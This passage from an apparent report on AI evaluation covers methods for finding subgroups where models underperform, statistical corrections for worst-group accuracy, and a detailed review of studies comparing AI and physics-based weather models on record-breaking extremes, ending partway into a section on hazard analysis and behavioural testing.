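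Another problem is that a system can score poorly on a small subgroup by chance. Yang and colleagues also report results for a commercial system that judges whether hotel reviews are positive. Out of six topics, it did worst on reviews about the swimming pool, with 50% accuracy against an average of 66.1%. There were only about 12 such reviews, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 21% to 79%, and pool reviews may be no harder to judge than the others.

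### How algorithms look for weak subgroups

A breakdown by name requires someone to think of the relevant property and to know which test items have it. Discovery algorithms try to do without both. Eyuboglu and colleagues define their target formally. A model *h* has degraded performance on a subgroup when

E[ ℓ(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 1 ] < E[ ℓ(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 0 ] − ε

Here *X* is an input and *Y* its correct answer. *S* is 1 for items inside the subgroup and 0 for items outside it, and ℓ is a score such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tester chooses ε, the smallest gap worth reporting. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it at 10 percentage points of accuracy when they tested trained models. They also require the subgroup to be coherent, meaning that an expert in the field could recognise what its members have in common. Without this condition, an algorithm could group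 all the model's errors together and return them as a subgroup.

Their own algorithm, Domino (2022), established a procedure that many later methods adapt. The full process has four steps, of which Domino performs the first three:

1. **Embed the items.** A neural network turns each test item into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that similar items end up close together. Domino uses networks trained on pairs of inputs and texts, which also give phrases a position in the same space.
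2. **Group the errors.** A clustering algorithm uses each item's position, its correct answer and the model's prediction. It puts items together if they resemble one another and the model makes the same kind of mistake on them.
3. **Describe each group.** The program compares a group's position with those of candidate phrases and returns the closest ones.
4. **Test the description.** Someone collects items that fit the description, including items that the model got right, and measures the model's accuracy on them.

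To test how well methods can discover weak subgroups, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 situations, each with a known weak subgroup. In some, the subgroup was rare in the training data. In others, the model had learned a misleading correlation, or many of the subgroup's training labels were wrong. Their method, Domino, found the known subgroup in 36% of the situations, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because Domino missed the subgroup in most situations, a developer who runs it and finds nothing has learned very little about whether the model has a weak subgroup.

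Later researchers have tried to improve the grouping, but coherence is hard to measure unless someone has already labelled the subgroups. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) measure coherence by linking each item to its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. They define a group's manifold compactness as the number of links between its members divided by the number of members. A group scores highly if its members are mostly one another's neighbours.

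Their algorithm, MCSD, then looks for a group that has both many errors and many links. It gives each item *i* a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ

where *l*ᵢ is the model's loss on the item (a measure of how wrong it was), and *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if item *j* is one of the nearest neighbours of item *i* and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets how much coherence counts relative to error. A cap on the total weight stops the group from growing to include the whole dataset. The items with the largest weights form the group.

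Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with Domino on the benchmark built by Domino's developers, by checking how many of the top ten items in each group belonged to the known weak subgroup:

| Cause of the weakness | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare in training data | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

MCSD's groups also had higher compactness, but this is weaker evidence because the algorithm maximises compactness directly.

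With MCSD, people have to describe the subgroups themselves. *Domino* and several later methods use a separate language-and-image model to write the descriptions. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that such a model has no connection to how the tested model reached its answers, so a description can fit the pictures and still miss the cause of the errors. Their method, CB-SLICE, applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts alone.

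CB-SLICE takes the items that the model got wrong and estimates how much switching each concept on or off would change the model's predictions. It keeps the most influential concepts and clusters the errors by the model's scores for them. It describes each cluster by the concepts that would do most to move items out of it if their values changed. Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

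A clear advantage of this method is that its descriptions come from quantities the model actually uses. However, it works only on models of this design, and its descriptions can't include a property that is missing from the model's list of concepts. It also clusters only errors, so "dark skin" could describe a cluster just because dark skin is common in the dataset. Someone still has to measure accuracy on all the photographs that fit the description.

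### Whether people draw the right conclusion

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) took this last step for many descriptions. They trained a model to detect everyday objects in photographs and studied its failures on five of them: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and a second algorithm, PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs. For comparison, the researchers made another 20 by picking photographs at random from the model's errors.

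Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw 20 photographs and wrote a hypothesis about where the model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students saw each group, and the 15 students wrote 180 hypotheses in total.

For each hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues then searched for matching photographs, whether or not the model had failed on them, and checked up to 40 by hand. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. They found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 hypotheses, which left 136 to score.

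| Source of the group | Photographs matching the hypothesis (out of 20) | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |

Both algorithms' groups had significantly more matching photographs than the random errors did. For the share of correct hypotheses, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even that result deserves some caution, because the 136 hypotheses are not independent. Each student wrote 12 of them, and three students saw each group. The matching photographs also came from the pool the algorithms had searched, and photographs set aside beforehand would have made a stricter test.

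The study found that a coherent group is no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Suppose a model misses 30% of airplanes at dusk and 30% at any other time. An algorithm that looks for similar errors might still return 20 photographs of missed airplanes at dusk. "Airplanes at dusk" would describe the group perfectly, even though the model is no worse at dusk. The finding casts doubt on using coherence, including manifold compactness, as a sign that a discovered weakness is real.

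The students also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same hypothesis for only a quarter of the groups the algorithms produced, and they gave three different hypotheses for 30% of the groups. If a developer publishes a limitation based on one person's description of a group, another person might have described a different limitation from the same evidence.

### Starting from a suspected failure

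Testers can avoid much of this by writing the description first. In context-aware testing, which Rauba and colleagues developed for data in tables, a language model reads a summary of the dataset and suggests where the tested model might fail and why. It then turns each suggestion into a rule and checks it against the data. For one medical dataset, it suggested that predictions would be worse for elderly patients, and the rule was "age 72 or over". Accuracy for those patients differed from the average by 19 points. It also suggested patients with several illnesses, but that difference was under 3 points and easily explained by chance, so the suggestion failed the check.

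On prostate cancer data, a logistic regression's accuracy on unseen patients differed by 37 points between this method's top subgroup and everyone else. The best of six algorithms that searched the data without suggestions reached a difference of 26 points. When Rauba and colleagues left out the check, the method's difference fell to 17 points, and four of the six search algorithms did better.

In a simulation, Rauba and colleagues made a model's predictions random for one, two or three out of five subgroups. When one subgroup was damaged, context-aware testing never missed it, while the rival methods missed it between 5% and 75% of the time. When three were damaged, context-aware testing missed 38% of them and the rival methods missed between 68% and 92%. But the simulated data described people by attributes such as age, race and income, which a language model will readily suggest. Rauba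 and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on meaningful column names.

For text, finding the cases that fit a suggested subgroup is often the harder part. Yang and colleagues found that searching hotel reviews for the word "location" picked up only 6% of the reviews about location. A hand-written list of related phrases raised this to 65%. Their tool, SemSlicer, instead asks a language model a yes-or-no question about each item, such as whether the text is related to Muslims. Sorting 6,000 online comments this way cost about $1.70 per subgroup, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

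A test of SemSlicer used 26 subgroups that had reference labels. According to those labels, the tested models did significantly worse on seven subgroups. SemSlicer sorted items imperfectly but still identified all seven. It also wrongly flagged HateCheck's comments about gay people, where the classifier's accuracy was 70.6% with the reference labels and 63.8% with SemSlicer's. A tester can measure accuracy correctly and still report a weakness that doesn't exist if the subgroup contains the wrong items.

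Testing suspected failures yields a description that users can understand and keeps the number of tests down, but it finds only failures that a person or language model thought to suggest. Yang and colleagues therefore regard discovery as complementary. An algorithm can propose a group from the errors, and the tester can then check the description on all the items that fit it.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

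A breakdown can also show whether the model with the best average is the right one to choose. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT (2025) studied what happens when people select a model for its accuracy in one setting and use it in another. Earlier studies had found that models that are more accurate on the original data are usually more accurate on the new data too. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for parts of the new data where the models with higher original accuracy do worse.

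Their largest example concerns chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 models on images from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. They recorded whether each model correctly judged whether each X-ray showed a medical finding. Across all the new images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original and new images was 0.86, close to the maximum of 1.

An algorithm called OODSelect then searched for a subset *s* of a fixed size that would make this correlation as low as possible:

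minimise corr( accuracy on original data, accuracy on *s* )

The search used only information about which models had got each image right. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated it for subsets of different sizes to find the largest one with a clearly negative correlation, which they defined as −0.3 or lower. For the X-rays, this subset had 55,000 images, about three quarters of the new data, and a correlation of −0.60. In the other six comparisons, which included wildlife photographs, tissue samples and online comments, the largest such subset made up between 6% and 50% of the new data.

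These percentages are the source of a widely repeated claim. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations support only the weaker claim that more accurate models tended to do worse on those subsets. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, so the best model overall might still do fairly well on them.

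There is good evidence that the reversals are more than noise. The algorithm chose images based on models' answers, so it was bound to find low correlations among those models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore measured the final correlations on models that had played no part in the search. Random subsets kept their strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficult images alone don't explain the result.

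But the check used new models on the same images. It gives no direct estimate of how many future X-rays would show the reversal. The pattern also disappeared for general-purpose models that could already interpret images and text and had no training on the task. For these, the correlations on the selected subsets were all positive, at 0.62 or higher. (Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because neither setting was the original one for such models.)

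A hospital would also struggle to act on the finding. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was about 11% more common in the X-ray subset than in the full data, so knowing that a patient has such a condition raises the chance that their X-ray belongs to the subset from 77% to only about 86%. The study shows that a strong average relationship can hide a reversal, but a doctor couldn't tell from this condition which patients the reversal affects.

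### Selection error in the worst subgroup

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of 100 subgroups, so none is weaker than the others, and a tester has 50 cases from each. The model will make five mistakes per subgroup on average, but by chance it will make more in some and fewer in others. The lowest-scoring subgroup will have about 11 mistakes, an accuracy of 78%. The chance that at least one subgroup scores 80% or lower is 92%.

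The size of this error depends on the number of subgroups and the number of cases in each:

| Subgroups examined | Cases in each | True accuracy in all | Expected accuracy of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 50 | 90% | 83% |
| 100 | 50 | 90% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 500 | 90% | 86.5% |

A developer who uses a smaller test set will therefore tend to report a lower worst-group accuracy for an equally good model. The ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because its formula assumes that the tester chose the subgroup before seeing its score. For 39 correct answers out of 50, the 95% interval is about 65% to 87%, which excludes the true value of 90%.

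The most dependable remedy is to use a confirmation set, which is fresh data for retesting only the subgroups that looked weak. If the lowest scorer in the example was just unlucky, its expected accuracy on new cases is 90%. If its true accuracy is 80%, the tester needs about 86 new cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 90%. Rare subgroups may not have that many unused cases, so the tester may have to collect more.

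If the tester used all the data in the search, they can correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 5% by the number of tests. With 100 subgroups, a result is significant only if its probability under chance alone is below 0.05%. A single subgroup with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 0.9% chance of scoring 78% or less, so the lowest-scoring subgroup in the example would look significant before the correction but not after.

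The same correction also makes real problems harder to detect. With 50 cases and no correction, a tester has a 56% chance of detecting a subgroup whose true accuracy is 80%. The chance falls to 29% after correcting for 10 tests and to 11% after correcting for 100. This is the main statistical argument for starting with a short list of suspected failures. A developer who only wants leads to investigate can use a less strict method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups.

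Correcting for the number of subgroups tested would change some of the published results. Yang and colleagues tested each of their 26 subgroups at the 5% threshold. For two of the seven they counted as weak, online comments about gay people and about Muslims, the probability of such a result by chance was between 1% and 5%, so neither would pass the corrected threshold of about 0.2%.

Intervals for the worst group need a similar adjustment. To be 95% confident that all 100 intervals contain their true values, the tester can calculate each one at the 99.95% level. The interval for the lowest-scoring group then widens to about 53% to 92%. It now includes the true value, but it is wide because 50 cases can establish little about a group picked as the worst of 100.

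Readers can judge a reported weakness only if the developer publishes how many subgroups it searched. An accuracy of 78% on 50 cases is fairly strong evidence of a problem if the developer tested one subgroup. If it tested 100 subgroups of that size, luck alone would produce at least one score that low 61% of the time. The count is harder to give for discovery algorithms, because they choose from an enormous number of possible groupings and there is no sensible number of tests to correct for. Developers who use these algorithms need a confirmation set, and they should report how many groups the algorithm returned, how many they checked on fresh data, and how many of those still showed the weakness.

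## Do AI weather models do worse on record extremes?

Researchers disagree about whether AI models forecast record-breaking weather worse than the older, physics-based models do. Such weather is rare, but a bad forecast of it can lead to deaths. Physics-based models solve equations that describe how the atmosphere moves, while AI models learn from decades of past weather and need far less computing power to run. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concluded in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the AI models do worse. In October, Zhang and three co-authors published a re-examination in which they found that the ranking depends on the measure of error used.

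### The original comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with three AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud, and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use. All of these models are deterministic, meaning each forecast gives a single value for each place and time.

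To define a record, they used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They took 244,450 grid cells covering the world's land outside Antarctica and found each cell's most extreme values for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017, roughly the period on which the AI models had trained. Any later value beyond these counted as a record, so a freakishly mild January night could qualify as a heat record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. (The number of separate weather events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells.)

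Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the weather of 2018.

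The AI models forecast too few records. They also tended to forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and these errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues liken this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They attribute it to a failure to extrapolate, because the patterns a neural network learns from past weather may not hold in more extreme conditions, whereas the equations of physics still apply.

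KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from Zhang's institute, quotes Zhang as advising against relying solely on AI for high-risk applications. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, quotes co-author Erich Fischer as calling the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. MeteoWeb's *Meteo estremo, i modelli fisici restano più affidabili dell'IA per le previsioni* (2026) presented the finding to Italian readers as a general ranking, with traditional methods remaining more reliable for exceptional weather.

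### Why errors on record days can mislead

Zhang and colleagues' main measure of error covers only the cases in which a record occurred. Apart from a square root, it is the outcome-weighted mean squared error:

outcome-weighted error = average of (forecast − observation)² over cases where a record occurred

Suppose certain summer days each have a 10% chance of reaching 40°C and a 90% chance of reaching 30°C, and the record is 38°C. One forecaster always predicts the average, 31°C, and another always predicts 40°C. Over all these days, the first has a mean squared error of 9 and the second has one of 90. On the record days alone, the errors are 81 and 0, so the second forecaster scores perfectly even though it raises a false alarm nine days out of ten.

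Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They write that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Judging forecasts this way also makes an honest forecaster look worse than they are. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, so someone asks whether the forecast had predicted such high demand. Even a well-calibrated forecast will tend to have been too low on days picked this way.

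The problem affects AI models more than HRES because of their training. Developers typically train a deterministic AI model to minimise its squared error, which leads it to predict the average of the possible outcomes. That average may be below the record even when a record is quite likely. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it predicts extreme values more often.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and included two checks. In one, they selected cases where the forecast, not the observation, broke the record, and HRES still had smaller errors than the operational GraphCast. But this check used only cases in which both models forecast a record, so it left out false alarms from HRES alone.

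The other check, which is more convincing, used precision-recall curves. These show what share of a model's record forecasts are right for each share of actual records that it predicts. To draw the curves, Zhang and colleagues shifted each model's forecasts up and down, so a model could not score better just by forecasting records more often. HRES did better than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind at all lead times.

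### Misses and false alarms

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the original result by comparing HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, a newer AI model. It tested all four models' 2022 forecasts, for one to ten days ahead, against the same estimates of the actual weather. With the outcome-weighted error, HRES generally did best on all three kinds of record, as it had originally.

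They then calculated three measures. The miss rate is the share of actual records that a model failed to forecast. The false alarm ratio is the share of its record forecasts that were wrong. Frequency bias is the number of records it forecast divided by the number that occurred, so a value below 1 means it forecast too few. The last two columns of the heat records table show these rates as counts.

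| Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Misses per 1,000 records | False alarms per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 816 | 182 |

HRES catches about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raises almost nine times as many false alarms. The outcome-weighted error reflects only the difference in records caught.

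Which model is better for a given user depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. For every 1,000 heat records, choosing HRES over Aurora avoids 263 misses and adds 878 false alarms. HRES is therefore the better choice if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For cold and wind records, the threshold is about 2 times. A city that opens cooling centres when a record is forecast may well judge a miss to be far more harmful than these thresholds require, but a company that halts work at every warning may not.

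A predictor that never forecasts a record would miss all 1,000 and raise no false alarms. HRES beats it only if a miss counts at least 1.9 times as much as a false alarm.

These ratios are rough. They pool all lead times, although a forecast for tomorrow is much more accurate than one for next week. They also treat all false alarms alike, including fairly accurate forecasts that were just above a record when the actual temperature was just below it.

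### An error that counts false alarms

Biegert and colleagues also used a threshold-weighted error, which covers every case but ignores any difference between forecast and observation that lies below the record. Let *x* be the amount by which the forecast exceeds the record and *y* the amount by which the observation does, with negative values for anything below it. Each case then adds the following to the total:

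| Case | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|
| Record forecast and observed (hit) | (*x* − *y*)² |
| Record observed but not forecast (miss) | *y*² |
| Record forecast but not observed (false alarm) | *x*² − 2*xy* |
| Neither | 0 |

On this measure, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally did best. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total for heat records. Pangu-Weather, which had the worst outcome-weighted error, often beat HRES here.

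However, this measure is also biased, because it penalises false alarms more than misses. Suppose the record is 35°C. If the forecast is 34°C and the temperature reaches 36°C, the forecast is a miss, with *x* = −1 and *y* = 1, and it adds 1 to the total. If the forecast is 36°C and the temperature reaches only 34°C, it is a false alarm and adds 1 + 2 = 3. Both forecasts are wrong by two degrees, but the false alarm counts three times as much. This is probably because the measure still rewards forecasting the average outcome, which is what the AI models learned to do. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the measure arguably favours those models, and that it may not suit users for whom a miss is the worse mistake.

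### How much the forecasts reveal

If temperatures have often broken the record when Aurora forecast one degree below it, a forecaster can treat such a forecast as a warning. The forecaster would then miss fewer records without any change to the model, but would also raise more false alarms.

Biegert and colleagues measured how useful each model would be after this kind of adjustment by converting its forecasts into probabilities, based on what had followed similar forecasts from the same model. HRES then did best at short lead times but was no longer consistently ahead at longer ones. A separate analysis suggested that all four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least. Most of the difference in the threshold-weighted error came from miscalibration, meaning that a model's forecasts were systematically too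 extreme or too cautious.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) had applied the same method to forecasts from 2020. GraphCast outperformed HRES on every kind of monthly record and at every lead time considered. Both studies describe potential performance, because they derived the adjustment from the same forecasts they scored. An office using a model in real time has to derive it from past forecasts, which include few record extremes.

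These results are hard to reconcile with the precision-recall curves, which also allow for adjustment but put HRES ahead. Two differences between the methods may explain this. The curves measure only whether a forecast crosses the record, while the probability score also takes into account by how much. The curves also apply the same adjustment everywhere, while the other method fits each location separately. No one has yet shown which of these differences matters, so it remains unsettled whether HRES is better at predicting when a record will fall, particularly in forecasts for the next few days.

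### Extrapolation or averaging

The cause matters more to a developer than the ranking. If AI models can't extrapolate, developers need different training data or a different design. If the models only predict averages, having them produce probabilities may be enough.

Errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken may reflect poor extrapolation, but averaging would also produce them. A forecast of the average of the possible outcomes will be furthest off when the weather is most surprising, and those tend to be the days that break records by the most.

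The original study also gives a reason to doubt that extrapolation explains all of the error. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned the operational version on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the 2020 test year. The 2020 records therefore weren't entirely new to it, but it still had larger errors on them than HRES and showed the same bias. A local record may also resemble events that a model has seen elsewhere. Temperatures that London has never had are common in other places, and Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar events in other regions.

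There is better evidence of poor extrapolation in climate modeling. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) describes a project that tests AI models of the atmosphere under conditions unlike their training data, such as a uniform rise in ocean temperature. The models' responses varied widely and were mostly unreliable. Gavin thinks this is because they rely on learned correlations continuing to hold. But a weather forecast a few days ahead starts from the current atmosphere, which may already contain much of the coming heat, so a model that responds unreliably to ocean warming could still forecast a heatwave well.

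### Models that forecast probabilities

Probabilistic models produce a set of many possible forecasts, called an ensemble, so they can give a record a 20% chance even when the ensemble's average is below it. But Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records, because these models learn from the same historical data.

In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They compared two probabilistic AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics ensemble with a simple statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

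They mainly used the Brier score to evaluate forecasts of whether a record would occur. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record happens and 0 if it doesn't. It avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it covers all cases and honest probabilities get the best expected score.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
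|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | (reference) | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI models had better Brier scores than both the uncorrected and corrected versions of the physics ensemble. The correction alone eliminated most of the cases in which the physics ensemble missed a record completely, but partly by giving records too high a probability.

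Wessel and colleagues also calculated the error on record days alone, this time using the average of each ensemble. The AI models' error was between 1.4 and 2.9 degrees, depending on the lead time, and the physics ensemble's was between 2.8 and 4.1. So the physics ensemble did worse when both sides forecast averages, even on the measure that had favoured the physics-based side in April. HRES had a much smaller error than the physics ensemble's average, although both come from the same forecasting system. This is strong evidence that the April result depended heavily on comparing a single simulation with models that predict averages.

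How far the AI models lead depends partly on which dataset is taken as the actual weather. Wessel and colleagues mostly used the European centre's own estimates, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 records appear in both. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at three days. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. There, the AI models improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score for records by 7% to 10% at three days and by 16% to 19% at three and a half days. But for about half of the station records, even the AI models had no forecast that was high enough.

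The study covers one variable and one year, so it doesn't test whether the original findings on cold and wind hold for this kind of model. The European centre has since increased the resolution of its ensemble, which may have narrowed the gap. Wessel and colleagues conclude that any weakness in extrapolation does not currently make probabilistic AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based alternative, not that AI models extrapolate well. *Beyond the record* (2026), another evaluation of probabilistic AI forecasts, also challenges the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

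### What a fair limitation statement would say

"AI is less reliable for extreme weather" is too broad a summary of these results. It leaves out which models the researchers tested and which mistakes they counted. A fair statement about Aurora could be almost as short:

In forecasts made one to ten days ahead, the operational version of Aurora missed 73% of the heat records set over land in 2022, compared with 47% for HRES. Aurora's record forecasts were false alarms 29% of the time, compared with 65% for HRES. Without further adjustment, HRES is the better choice if a missed record is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. These figures do not apply to later versions or to models that forecast probabilities.

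The field moves quickly, so the model versions matter. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher not involved in the April study, told Tandon that its three AI models already belonged to an older generation. By November, Gavin was listing WeatherNext 3, a successor to the version Wessel and colleagues had tested a month earlier, among the leading forecast models. The advice to run physics-based and AI models in parallel is easier to defend than the ranking, since the two kinds of model make different mistakes.

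The statement also has to help someone who doesn't yet know what the weather will do. "Record heat" is not a context in the sense used earlier, because nobody can be sure of a record until it happens. A false alarm ratio is more practical, because a forecaster can see when the model predicts a record and can use the ratio to judge how often such predictions are wrong. For misses, a developer could report how often a record is broken when the model's forecast falls within one degree of the existing record. Forecasters could use that rate to decide when to issue a warning even though the model hasn't predicted a record.

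## Searching for worst-case behaviour and proving limits on it

The comparisons so far used inputs already collected, such as letters, X-rays or a year of weather. Such collections may not include the inputs that cause a system's worst failures, so testers also choose inputs deliberately. They can plan which conditions to cover, write tests for particular behaviours, or have an algorithm search for failures. For some systems, they can instead prove that no input in a defined set causes a particular failure.

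### Planning what to cover

Engineers who plan test coverage start with the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work. Suppose they describe the conditions for a train's obstacle-detection camera by weather, light, season, speed and type of track, with four values for each. That gives 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. If they can't test them all, they can choose 16 tests that together include every possible pair of values. But those tests include only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values. If the camera fails only in fog, at dusk, on a curve, there is a three-in-four chance that the tests miss that combination.

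Covering every condition also doesn't show how often each one occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes adding probabilities to the list. Engineers specify how common each value is on its own, such as the share of foggy days, and how conditions depend on one another, such as summer usually being warmer. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination, and testers draw cases in those proportions. Without this step, the score depends on the mix of cases the tester happens to choose, as in the letter-sorting example. However, the drawn cases are only as representative as the engineers' estimates.

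According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), developers of automated cars can state most operating conditions in advance, including weather, road classes and speeds, but the conditions of military command are much harder to specify. An opponent may deliberately create a situation that nobody listed. A claim of full coverage therefore applies only to the listed conditions, and readers need to see the list to judge the claim.

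For general-purpose models, Khlaaf suggests describing each intended use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could enter, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. Assessors use these headings to identify hazards and record them in a table. In one sample entry, the training data of a skin cancer classifier underrepresent some groups, the trigger is its use on a person who is not white, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. Assessors then rank the hazards by probability and severity. Khlaaf does not say how to estimate the probability for an AI system, so the table is more useful for identifying hazards than for deciding which to address first.

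Some hazards arise from how people and software work together, even when each part does its job. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) look for these hazards with System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they consider whether taking, omitting or mistiming it could be dangerous, and then work out how that might happen.

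One of Rismani and colleagues' three cases is a model in development that would warn clinicians about sepsis in premature babies. An analyst might list "no alert while a baby is becoming ill" as a dangerous omission, and trace it to a measurement that busy staff enter late. Testing the model on complete records wouldn't reveal this problem. They also applied the method to an insulin controller and to image generators that artists use for storyboards. The cases show that the method can be applied to quite different AI systems, but they don't measure what share of the hazards an analyst would find.

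### Known and unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a car industry standard for hazards that occur when nothing is broken, such as when software can't correctly perceive its surroundings. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard calls the specific conditions that set off a hazard "triggering conditions". They can include foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while the car is partly driving itself.

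The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: evaluate the risk and change the design if necessary | Area 3: search for these scenarios and show that the remaining risk is low |

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that, under the standard's 2019 predecessor, testers move a hazard from area 3 to area 2 by identifying it, and engineers move it from area 2 to area 1 by fixing it.

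A smaller area 3 doesn't necessarily mean a safer car. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress that the areas represent numbers of scenarios, and that risk also depends on how likely each scenario is and how much harm it does. The standard also requires engineers to account for links between a scenario and its trigger. For example, low sun may blind a camera at the hour when children walk to school. Multiplying the overall frequency of low sun by the overall frequency of children on the road would then understate the risk.

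*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, points out that the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. This makes a published list of known hazards hard to interpret, because a long list could mean that the car is dangerous or that the search was thorough. It would help to know how many new hazards the latest round of testing found. If each round still finds as many as the one before, many more probably remain undiscovered.

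### Tests of a stated behaviour

Developers of language software adopted a similar kind of planning in 2020, when Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a method called CheckList. Testers fill in a grid, with abilities such as handling negation down the side and three types of test across the top:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with a known answer. A program that judges reviews shouldn't call "the food is not poor" negative.
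- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one person's name with another.
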